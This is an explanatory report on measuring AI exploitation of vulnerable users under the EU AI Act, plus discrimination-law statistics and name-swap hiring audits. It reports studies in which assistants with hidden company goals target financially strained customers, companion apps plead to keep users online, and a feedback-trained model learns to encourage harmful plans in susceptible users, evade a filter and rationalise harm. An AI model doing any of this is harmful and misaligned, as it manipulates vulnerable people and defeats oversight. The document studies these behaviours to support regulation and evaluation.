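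Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under point (b), because anyone can experience it. If a chatbot keeps a lonely 40-year-old online by pleading, point (b) does not apply, although point (a) might. If the user is 13, a regulator can argue that point (b) applies because the child gave in due to their age. The same message can therefore fall under different bans depending on who receives it.

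The Commission interprets exploitation as "objectively making use" of a vulnerability in a harmful way, which suggests that it doesn't have to be intentional. A product that disabled people cannot use does not exploit them, since it only excludes them. A system that accidentally disadvantages poor people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them either. That changes if the provider knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause them significant harm, but does nothing to correct it. A provider could learn this from its own test, which gives it a reason not to run one.

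Unlike point (a), point (b) does not require an appreciable impairment of the ability to make an informed decision, because, the Commission explains, the vulnerability already reduces that ability. An evaluator can therefore measure whether users' behaviour changed without testing whether they understood their options, since a chatbot can exploit a child who understands them.

This leaves three things to measure: whether a model behaves differently towards vulnerable users, whether the same behaviour affects them more than other users, and whether the model detects their weakness and targets it.

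### Different behaviour towards vulnerable users

The simplest way to look for differences in behaviour is to send a model pairs of messages that differ only in the user's situation. Jiang, Li and colleagues did this in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), using the kind of assistant that companies put on their websites. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether to take a $150 airline voucher or a $420 refund. They asked each model 20 times which option it recommended, and kept the decision only if the model clearly favoured one. Then they set the other option as the company's goal in the assistant's instructions, which customers can't see.

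Each customer's message included a sentence about their situation. In one pair of messages, this was either "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now". The other pairs concerned anxiety, knowledge of the subject and having someone to talk to. Two LLM judges recorded whether each of 619,600 replies from 15 models pushed the company's option and whether it used the customer's situation to do so. For example, one assistant recommended the voucher to a customer because money was tight, although the refund was worth $270 more.

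A model with something to sell may use whatever the customer has mentioned, so a raw count of such replies would not show that it targets vulnerable people. Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated a difference in differences:

targeting effect = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

V is the share of replies to vulnerable customers that use their situation to push the option, and C is the same share for the control customers. The subscript is 1 when the assistant has a company goal and 0 when it has none. Suppose the goal raises the share from 2% to 20% for customers who are short of money, and from 1% to 9% for those who are not. The targeting effect is then 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points.

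The table gives the results for the nine open-source models when their instructions only stated the goal. The last column shows how the Commission's guidelines apply to each situation.

| What the customer mentions | Targeting effect | Does point (b) cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money is very tight | +10.4 points | Yes, if the cause is poverty, unemployment or heavy debt |
| Feeling very anxious | +6.7 points | Only if the anxiety is due to a disability or another listed source |
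| Not understanding the subject | −3.4 points | Not by itself |
| Having nobody to talk to | No significant effect | Not by itself |

The models differed widely. For customers short of money, the newest Gemini model in the test had a targeting effect of 21.6 points, while GPT-5.4-mini's was −6.7 points. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies. A provider whose assistant exploits poor customers would therefore struggle to argue that the behaviour is technically unavoidable. When told to hide the goal and write like neutral advisers, the open-source models pushed the company's option in 26.2% of replies instead of 54.1%, but their targeting effect for customers short of money remained about 10 points.

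A model with a targeting effect of zero may still be exploiting poor customers. Suppose an assistant tells poor customers that the voucher will ease their money worries, and tells rich ones that they can easily afford to give up the refund. It scores zero because it uses both situations equally often. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw rates as well. The labels are also less certain than the large sample suggests. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two judges reached 0.85 on whether a reply pushed the option, but only 0.60 on whether it used the customer's situation.

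### Child-safety benchmarks

Treating users differently can also protect them. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask and put them to 13 models in three ways: with no sign of the user's age, with wording that suggested a child, and with the age range stated in the model's instructions. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safe content, suitable language and clear boundaries. Compared with giving no sign of age, suggesting a child through wording raised the average score by 0.887 points, and stating the age range raised it by 1.667.

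A low score without age cues mostly shows that the model failed to protect a child, which is different from exploiting one. The judge found that 88% of these answers did not suit a child's stage of development. But a model that explains reproduction in adult terms is not making use of the child's immaturity. Even some very dangerous answers fall outside the ordinary meaning of "exploits". For example, the models recommended an unsuitable family member in 24.6% of 65 answers to children whose parent or relative might have been hurting them.

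When the wording suggested a child, the share of answers with factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6%, while most other problems became less common. A single safety score could therefore hide the increase in factual errors.

*CAREBench* (2026) comes closer to point (b) because it covers grooming, manipulation and emotional dependency. It measures the share of unacceptable responses and found serious gaps in every frontier model tested. An evaluator would still have to show that a model used the child's age, since many of the same responses might be unacceptable for an adult.

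Models that are better at keeping children talking may be less suitable for them. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models for risks to three age groups between birth and 18, and found that more interactive models tended to be less age-appropriate (a correlation of −0.48). One of the Commission's examples of exploitation is an AI toy that keeps children playing by rewarding increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. To test for this, an evaluator would need to follow a long conversation and check whether the toy sets riskier challenges when the child loses interest.

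### Different effects of the same behaviour

A model that treats everyone alike can still be more dangerous for some people. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three models for advice on health and money, including how to manage debt. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. An LLM judge rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, both with and without the client's profile.

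When the judge did not see the client's profile, it scored the answers about 5, or "safe". When it saw the profiles of highly vulnerable clients, it scored the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five facts about the client to the question, so that the models could adapt their advice. The score for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score given without the profile.

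The team did not check the judge against human experts. A judge given details of a client's illness and debts might mark down any answer, however careful. An evaluator could check for this by including answers that experts consider safe for everyone. Nobody acted on the advice, so the study could help to show that harm is likely, but not that a model distorted anyone's decision.

Measuring behaviour requires experiments on people. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* provides the best evidence on the pleading chatbot. The researchers said goodbye 200 times to each of six companion apps. Across five of them, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none.

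They then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a plain goodbye, 42 seconds after a message pleading with them not to leave because the companion needed them, and 98 seconds after a message hinting that there was one more thing to tell them. Many were not enjoying themselves. In a sample of conversations where people kept writing after a manipulative message, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go.

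These results show an effect on adults in general, but not that the effect is larger for children or disabled people. The European Commission's dark-pattern experiment did compare groups and found a slightly higher error rate among vulnerable consumers, but some of that difference might also appear on a website without dark patterns. To rule that out, researchers have to measure the design's effect in each group and compare the two effects.

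### How many participants a comparison takes

Comparing two effects takes far more people than measuring one. Suppose N people take part, half of them vulnerable, and researchers randomly assign half of each group to a chatbot and the rest to a control. If the outcome has a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty due to sampling, are:

average effect: 2σ / √N

difference between the two groups' effects: 4σ / √N

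The error doubles because each group's effect is estimated from only half the participants, and subtracting one effect from the other combines their errors. Errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving them takes four times as many people. If the difference is also only half as large as the average effect, the error has to halve again, which takes sixteen times as many people in total. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives this reasoning in a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

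Suppose a chatbot raises the share of people who choose a risky fund from 20% to 30%. The table shows roughly how many participants researchers need for an 80% chance of detecting each result at the usual 5% significance level.

| Result to detect | Participants |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 10 points | 580 |
| A 10-point difference between equal-sized groups | 2,300 |
| A 5-point difference between equal-sized groups | 9,300 |
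| A 5-point difference when 10% of participants are vulnerable | 26,000 |

The last row shows why researchers should recruit extra vulnerable people instead of relying on a random sample of users. Medical trials have the same problem. In an example from *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses*, a cancer trial needs 120 patients in each arm to detect a drug's effect, but 449 to detect that it works on only one of two grades of tumour.

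Few studies of AI manipulation are large enough to reliably detect the 5-point difference. The nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind averaged about 1,100 participants each. A study with 580 people would have only about a 10% chance of detecting that difference. If it did, its estimate would be at least 2.8 times the true difference, because a smaller estimate would not be statistically significant. A small study that found "no significant difference" is therefore not good evidence that a provider's chatbot affects children and adults equally.

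A regulator may not need to compare vulnerable people with everyone else, because point (b) does not require the effect on vulnerable people to be larger. An experiment could recruit only people in debt and compare those who used the chatbot with a control group. About 580 participants would be enough to detect a 10-point effect. However, this experiment would not show that participants' debt was the reason the chatbot influenced them. The Commission applies point (a) instead where the exploitation works regardless of people's particular vulnerabilities, so without also testing people who are not in debt, the regulator might bring the case under the wrong ban.

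### Targeting learned in training

A system can learn to target susceptible people without anyone asking it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, to earn positive feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Most rewarded the chatbot for sound advice, but a minority rewarded it for encouraging them. The researchers gave that minority backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

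Even when only 2% of users belonged to this minority, the model learned to recognise them from those clues. It encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The model also treated two almost identical users differently when the researchers varied only their character traits.

Gullibility is not one of the three sources of vulnerability in point (b), so this exact behaviour would more naturally fall under point (a). But training of this kind rewards whatever earns good feedback, and a model could plausibly learn to spot children or people with a mental illness if they responded as gullible users do. The average user would see nothing wrong here, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the average consumer may be an unhelpful standard when an AI system tailors manipulative messages to individuals.

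Evaluators can also miss the problem if they look only at averages. If a model gave harmful advice to 80% of a group that made up 2% of users, only 1.6% of all users would receive it. A random sample of 100 users would have a 13% chance of including nobody from the group. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no change in its scores on standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Evaluators are more likely to find this behaviour if they vary one trait at a time and report each group separately.

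The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also used another model to filter out problematic conversations. In a setting where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed travel bookings, the filter stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

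The model's written reasoning was not reliable evidence either, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A regulator who looked there for an "objective" of exploitation might find only kind intentions. Williams and colleagues also found the problem in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters, but did not use feedback from real people in training. Their experiments show that this kind of targeting can arise, but do not measure how often it occurs in products on sale.

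### Substitutes for vulnerable participants

Researchers can't ethically expose children to harm to test a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) therefore describes a benchmark that uses simulated children, and reports that leading models were less safe with younger simulated users. Such results apply to real children only to the extent that the simulated children behave like them.

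The evidence on simulated adults is discouraging. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared how often AI agents completed tasks for real and simulated users. Even for Americans, whom the researchers expected language models to imitate best, the success rates differed by about 15 percentage points on average. Tests with simulated users understated the agents' success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones, so an evaluator could not correct the results by adding the same amount to every score.

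Simulated people may also be too sensible. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that simulated users often applied security advice too strictly or behaved in an idealised way. For example, real people disclose more personal information when they have explicit control over it, but some of the simulations did the opposite. The paper recommends using simulations to generate hypotheses, but not to estimate effect sizes. A manipulative toy could pass a test that uses simulated children if they resist sales pressure better than real children do.

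Simulated users are more reliable when the evaluator measures only the model's conduct and keeps the user's side of the conversation fixed. In the audit of companion apps, GPT-4o wrote the small talk, but each goodbye came from a prepared list. Longer conversations in which the simulated user improvises are less reliable. In the DeepMind study, Gemini used manipulative cues more than twice as often with simulated users as with real people.

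Adults can stand in for some vulnerable groups but not for children, because that would remove the immaturity the experiment is meant to test. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) cites medical AI, where reusing adult data made results for children markedly worse. Many older people, disabled people and people in debt do not need a substitute, because they can consent to a low-stakes experiment themselves.

Even real members of a vulnerable group may be susceptible to manipulation in one setting and not in another. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people gave in to manipulative advisers more readily on financial decisions than on emotional ones. A small study by Asif and colleagues also suggests that susceptibility depends on wording and context and may not be a fixed trait. An evaluator who finds that older people resist a chatbot's investment advice should not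 assume they would also resist its advice about medicines.

Usage logs record what real people did, without exposing anyone to new risks. A company that already compares how users respond to a pleading farewell and a plain goodbye could analyse teenagers and adults separately. But companies often do not know who is vulnerable. Arif and colleagues observed that many questions relevant to children contain no obvious sign that a child is asking, and few people tell a chatbot about a disability or a debt. Trying to infer these facts from private conversations would create a privacy problem.

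Exploitation is also hard to detect in logs. Jiang and colleagues tested automatic detectors on replies that pushed a company's option. General-purpose LLM judges averaged at most 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A detector trained for the task reached 83%, but it missed more exploitative replies to vulnerable customers than to control customers. When the assistant had instructions to hide its goal, detectors trained on openly stated goals could barely tell whether the company had set a goal, so a regulator would also need to see the instructions.

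Complaints are probably the weakest substitute because, as with mild dark patterns, an effective tactic may annoy few people. In the companion experiment, people stayed online longest, for 98 seconds, when the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, and only 4% of the replies that the researchers classified were negative. When it pretended to grab the user's arm, people stayed for 63 seconds and 33% of the classified replies were negative. Young children and people with severe cognitive impairments may not complain because they may not realise that anything is wrong.

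## What does discrimination testing show about turning law into numbers?

Jiang and colleagues tested for exploitation by sending a model pairs of customer messages that differed in one detail. Civil rights groups used the same method to test American landlords in the 1970s. US courts and agencies also began using ratios and significance tests in discrimination law that decade, so evaluators can draw on about fifty years of evidence about how lawyers use such numbers.

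### How disparate impact got its numbers

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma or passing scores on general intelligence tests for its better jobs. In 1960, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that these requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, because they excluded Black applicants at a far higher rate than white applicants and had no significant connection to job performance. The requirements were unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group.

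The Court did not specify how large the disadvantage had to be. In 1978 four federal agencies gave a working answer in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the four-fifths rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The measure behind the rule is the impact ratio:

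impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If an employer hires 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio is 70%, which is below the 80% threshold, so the employer fails the test. The threshold has no deep justification. Advisers to California's employment commission chose it in the early 1970s as a compromise between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%. Some would have preferred a significance test, but the commission's investigators could not easily calculate one.

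The Supreme Court took up significance tests in two cases in 1977. *Castaneda v. Partida* concerned grand juries in a Texas county where 79.1% of the population was Mexican American. Over 11 years the county summoned 870 people, of whom 339 were Mexican American. A random draw would have produced about 688. The Court compared the shortfall with the standard deviation, which describes how far a random draw typically strays from its expected result:

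standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

The shortfall of 349 people is about 29 standard deviations. The Court said in a footnote that, in large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. The usual 5% level of statistical significance corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations.

In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the size of the hiring gap depended on the area used for comparison. A school district outside St Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. Black teachers made up 15.4% of the area's teachers if the city of St Louis was included, and 5.7% if it was not. The district had hired about 47 fewer Black teachers than expected using the first figure, a gap of more than six standard deviations, and about eight fewer using the second, a gap of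 less than two. A significance test cannot determine which comparison is right, and the Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court to decide. Both 1977 cases concerned intentional discrimination, but courts later applied the test to disparate impact.

### When the measures disagree

The impact ratio measures how large a gap is, while a significance test measures how easily chance could have produced it. In these invented examples, the two often lead to different conclusions.

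| First group hired | Second group hired | Impact ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| 25 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,700 of 10,000 | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| 980 of 1,000 | 940 of 1,000 | 0.96 | 4.6 |

The employer with 20 applicants fails the four-fifths rule. But if both groups had the same chance of a job, a gap at least this large would appear about 65% of the time. If one job had gone to an applicant from the other group, each group would have had four jobs and the ratio would have been 1. With 50 applicants in each group, the same difference in hiring rates would just reach statistical significance.

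The employer with 20,000 applicants passes comfortably, although chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 45,000 times. If it had hired the second group at the same rate as the first, it would have hired another 300 people.

The last employer looks almost perfect because it hires nearly everyone. But it rejects 2% of the first group and 6% of the second, so a lawyer for the rejected applicants could truthfully say the second group was three times as likely to be rejected.

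The guidelines account for some of these problems. Agencies may disregard a ratio below four-fifths if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant, and they may act on a ratio above four-fifths if the gap is both statistically and practically significant. This discretion makes the four-fifths rule partly a standard rather than a strict rule.

Statistical significance is an even weaker guide when an AI model makes the decisions. An employer's sample is limited by the number of people who apply, but an evaluator can run a model as often as the budget allows. With a million runs for each group, hiring rates of 50% and 49.8% differ by 2.8 standard deviations. An evaluator who looks only for significance can therefore find discrimination in almost any model by running it enough times, or avoid finding it by stopping after a hundred runs.

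### The number only opens the case

Congress wrote a three-step procedure for disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, sets out the steps. First, the person suing must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

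Suppose an employer's software rejects everyone who lives more than ten miles away, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. The employer might answer with records showing that employees who live far away often arrive late or quit. An applicant might reply that asking people how they would get to work predicts lateness just as well and excludes fewer Black applicants. The ratio does not help a court assess either argument, and the statute does not define "business necessity". An employer can therefore win with a ratio of 0.5 or lose with a ratio of 0.85.

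The first step also requires more than a ratio. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), white workers held most of the better jobs at an Alaskan salmon cannery, while most of the cannery workers were not white. The Supreme Court ruled that this imbalance was not enough evidence, and that the workers who sued had to identify the specific practice that caused it. Congress overrode a different part of the judgment in 1991 and kept this requirement, but it let people challenge a whole decision process if they can show that its elements cannot be separated. That exception may suit neural networks, which combine many details about an applicant in ways that even their developers struggle to untangle.

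### Paired and correspondence tests

A paired test compares how two cases are treated when they differ in only one trait. In a correspondence test, the cases are written applications from invented people. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) explains that this design can isolate the cause of a difference in treatment because only the trait changes while everything relevant to the job stays the same.

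Paired tests and impact ratios provide evidence of different kinds of discrimination. A paired test detects disparate treatment, where a decision-maker treats someone worse because of a protected trait. Suppose hiring software rejects everyone with a two-year gap in their employment, and this excludes more women than men. A test that changes only the applicant's name would miss this, because both versions have the same gap. An impact ratio calculated from real applicants could reveal it, but would not show whether the software also treats applicants worse for having women's names.

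In the best-known correspondence test, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent about 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with distinctively white names, such as Emily and Greg, got callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) used the same method, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. About 25% of applicants with white names heard back, and a distinctively Black name reduced that rate by 2.1 percentage points.

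The impact ratio is 0.67 in the first study and about 0.92 in the second. Under the four-fifths rule, the first result would count as evidence of discrimination and the second generally would not, mainly because employers in the second study contacted far more people. Yet the second result leaves little doubt that names affected decisions. The average also hid large differences between companies. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating and expected no more than about 5% of those findings to be false.

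US housing law gives testers unusual power to sue. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a Black tester asked about apartments in Virginia and was told none were available, while a white tester was told there were vacancies. Neither wanted to rent. The Fair Housing Act forbids lying to "any person" about availability because of race, so the Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue. The white tester, who had been told the truth, could not sue on the same basis.

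Testers who apply for jobs they do not want have had mixed success in court. One federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1994, and another let testers sue under Title VII in 2000. Researchers who send invented résumés directly to a language model are in a weaker legal position than these testers because no employer has refused them anything. Their results could still support a real applicant's case if the employer used the same model in a similar way.

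### Name-swap audits of language models

A name-swap audit applies a correspondence test to a model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) closely followed the design of the 2022 field experiment. It tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles written for 6,006 real job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

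Only pairs with one "yes" and one "no" show a difference. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. That is a difference of 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 points for white names | 1.9 points for men |
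| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.8 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 point for Black names | 2.1 points for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7 points for Black names | 0.2 points for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not significant | Not significant |

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black ones, by up to 3.0 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training after 2023 reversed the bias. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one model in the study was released before 2024.

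The reversed gaps are also a legal problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that Title VII gives majority and minority groups the same protection from disparate treatment. The four-fifths rule would miss many of the gaps, whichever group they favour. A gap of 2.1 percentage points breaks the rule only if the model calls back fewer than about 11% of the favoured group.

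Another audit found no bias in hiring, lending and medical triage when applications differed only by name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of the 36 comparisons Vohra and Ravikiran had planned in advance remained significant after a correction for running so many tests. Without such a correction, 36 independent comparisons with no real difference would have an 84% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the 5% level.

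*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) could detect a gap of about half a percentage point in yes-or-no hiring decisions, so a gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's would probably have shown up. The researchers also planted artificial disparities in some of the data to check how well their method recovered them, which evaluators should do more often.

Its most important finding for legal testing is that the choice between rating and ranking applicants had effects comparable to those of the applicants' demographic group. An employer might use a model to score each résumé separately, while an auditor asks it to rank several. The auditor could then pass or fail a procedure that the employer does not use. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found a related problem in a test with Indian names. The names had no overall effect on scores, but when models compared several résumés at once, the order of the résumés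 significantly affected the choice.

Averages can also hide unstable decisions. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) gave models résumés under eight different names and had them write summaries, which other models then scored. Scoring the original résumés directly produced consistent racial differences. When the scoring models saw only the evaluative sentence from each summary, no group consistently did worse, but scores for the same résumé still varied with the name. The researchers measured this with a flip rate, the share of pairs of names that fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. If *k* of the eight versions pass:

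flip rate = k × (8 − k) / 28

If four versions pass, the rate is 16/28, or 57%. A model could make many such arbitrary decisions and still have an impact ratio of exactly 1, as long as no group failed more often than another. An applicant who failed because of a name would have reason to complain, but the group average would not show it.

Names are an imperfect stand-in for race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests the actions of AI agents, notes that Hispanic names may also suggest that someone was born abroad. Only 4 of its 34 results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A test can also misrepresent the decision it is meant to examine. In this benchmark, agents had to decide whether to escalate a medical case, but a clinician objected that triage assigns patients a priority and does not reject them.

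A model that passes a name-swap audit may still discriminate on race through clues other than names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that still contained subtle social and cultural markers. The models tended to rank the eight groups in a similar order. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.73 when they compared candidates directly and 0.42 when they scored and shortlisted candidates with written reasons. Other researchers have found that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone.

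### Europe's open-ended test

EU law has a concept similar to disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. Under the 2000 directive on racial equality, it occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at "a particular disadvantage", unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. Neither the directive nor the Court of Justice has set a fixed threshold.

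In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, an impact ratio of 0.89. The Court said these figures alone did not appear to show that a considerably smaller share of women qualified, but that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time. When the case returned to Britain, the House of Lords decided that the gap was persistent enough, but that the government had justified the rule.

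Statistics may not be necessary. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but less than two metres elsewhere. The Court held that a "particular disadvantage" does not have to be especially serious or obvious. Anyone could see that residents had trouble reading their meters, and the Court was concerned that the practice stigmatised the district.

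Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) argues that cases like these prevent developers from programming EU equality law into a system. European judges decide in context which groups to compare, what counts as a disadvantage, how large it must be and what evidence can prove it. Their answers vary between cases and countries. A developer who picks one fairness measure and threshold therefore makes a decision that the law leaves to judges.

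Wachter and colleagues still propose a measure, conditional demographic disparity, as a minimum standard for statistical evidence. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, among people who are alike in some relevant respect:

disparity exists if D_R > A_R

D is the group's share of those rejected, A is its share of those accepted, and R is the set of attributes held constant. In this invented example, 100 women and 100 men apply for two jobs.

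| Job | Women accepted | Men accepted | Women's share of those accepted | Women's share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 20% | 20% |
| Office | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Both together | 28 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 35% | 60% |

Overall, women make up 60% of those rejected and 35% of those accepted, and their impact ratio is 0.54. There is no disparity within each job. The women did worse overall because most of them applied for the office job, which has a lower acceptance rate.

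The measure is useful because it requires the analyst to state what is held constant, but that choice can hide discrimination. If the employer had steered women away from warehouse jobs, comparing applicants within each job would remove the evidence. Comparing only people with unbroken employment could hide a penalty for maternity leave. Deciding which attributes are legitimate to hold constant is much the same as deciding whether the employer has justified the practice, which a court has to do.

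Companies can make the measure less informative when they turn it into software. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a tool for checking models for bias, calculates the difference D − A for each subgroup and averages the results, weighted by subgroup size. If one job disadvantages women and another of the same size disadvantages men equally, the average is zero.

*Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) took up the proposal by training models under fairness constraints in three scenarios. The constraints worked differently in each scenario, and the researchers concluded that whether a model's decisions are legally fair depends on the case and its justification. On balance, this supports the argument for context.

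In 2023, Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth raised a more fundamental challenge, arguing that some algorithmic bias that lawyers usually classify as indirect is really direct discrimination, which EU law rarely allows anyone to justify. If they are right, a court may not have to weigh a disparity against an employer's aims in those cases. The title of Wachter and colleagues' paper is also stronger than its proposal, under which software could calculate the statistical evidence and judges would interpret it.

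### New York's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios for automated hiring and promotion tools, but it sets no minimum ratio. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. An independent auditor must calculate the ratios every year for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates that it uses the tool. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with Local Law 144, although it may break other laws.

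Many hiring tools produce scores and leave the decision to the employer. Under the city's rules, these tools are tested by comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a reassuring ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top 5% overall, it interviews about 6.1% of the first group and 4.0% of the second, a ratio of 0.66.

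Comparing every group with the most selected one also exaggerates gaps when there are many small groups. Suppose a tool selects 20% of every group on average, and an audit covers ten groups of 100 people. By chance alone, the highest group selection rate will typically be about 26% and the lowest about 14%, a ratio of roughly 0.5. *AgentFairBench* similarly warns against mistaking noise for bias when comparing many groups at once.

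Few applicants see these numbers. In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that human recruiters keep enough control for the law not to apply. Employers make that decision themselves and do not have to publish it. Those with poor ratios have the strongest reason to decide that the law does not cover them, so the published ratios probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

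In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also reported that 75% of their test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. The law specified in some detail how to calculate a ratio but was much less clear about who had to calculate one, and the city did little to check compliance.

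### Where US federal policy stands

The four-fifths rule was designed to measure disparate impact, a concept the federal government has largely stopped supporting. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order also requires agencies to give such cases low priority, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. A letter from Representative Bobby Scott to the EEOC's chair cites a September 2025 news report that the agency would close workers' disparate-impact complaints.

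Other agencies have changed their rules. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funding in December 2025. The housing department, HUD (2026), proposed changes to its disparate-impact rules in January 2026 but does not appear to have finalised them. In lending, a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test" (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*), which had been in the regulations since 1977 (National Consumer Law Center, NCLC). Two organisations sued over the change on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

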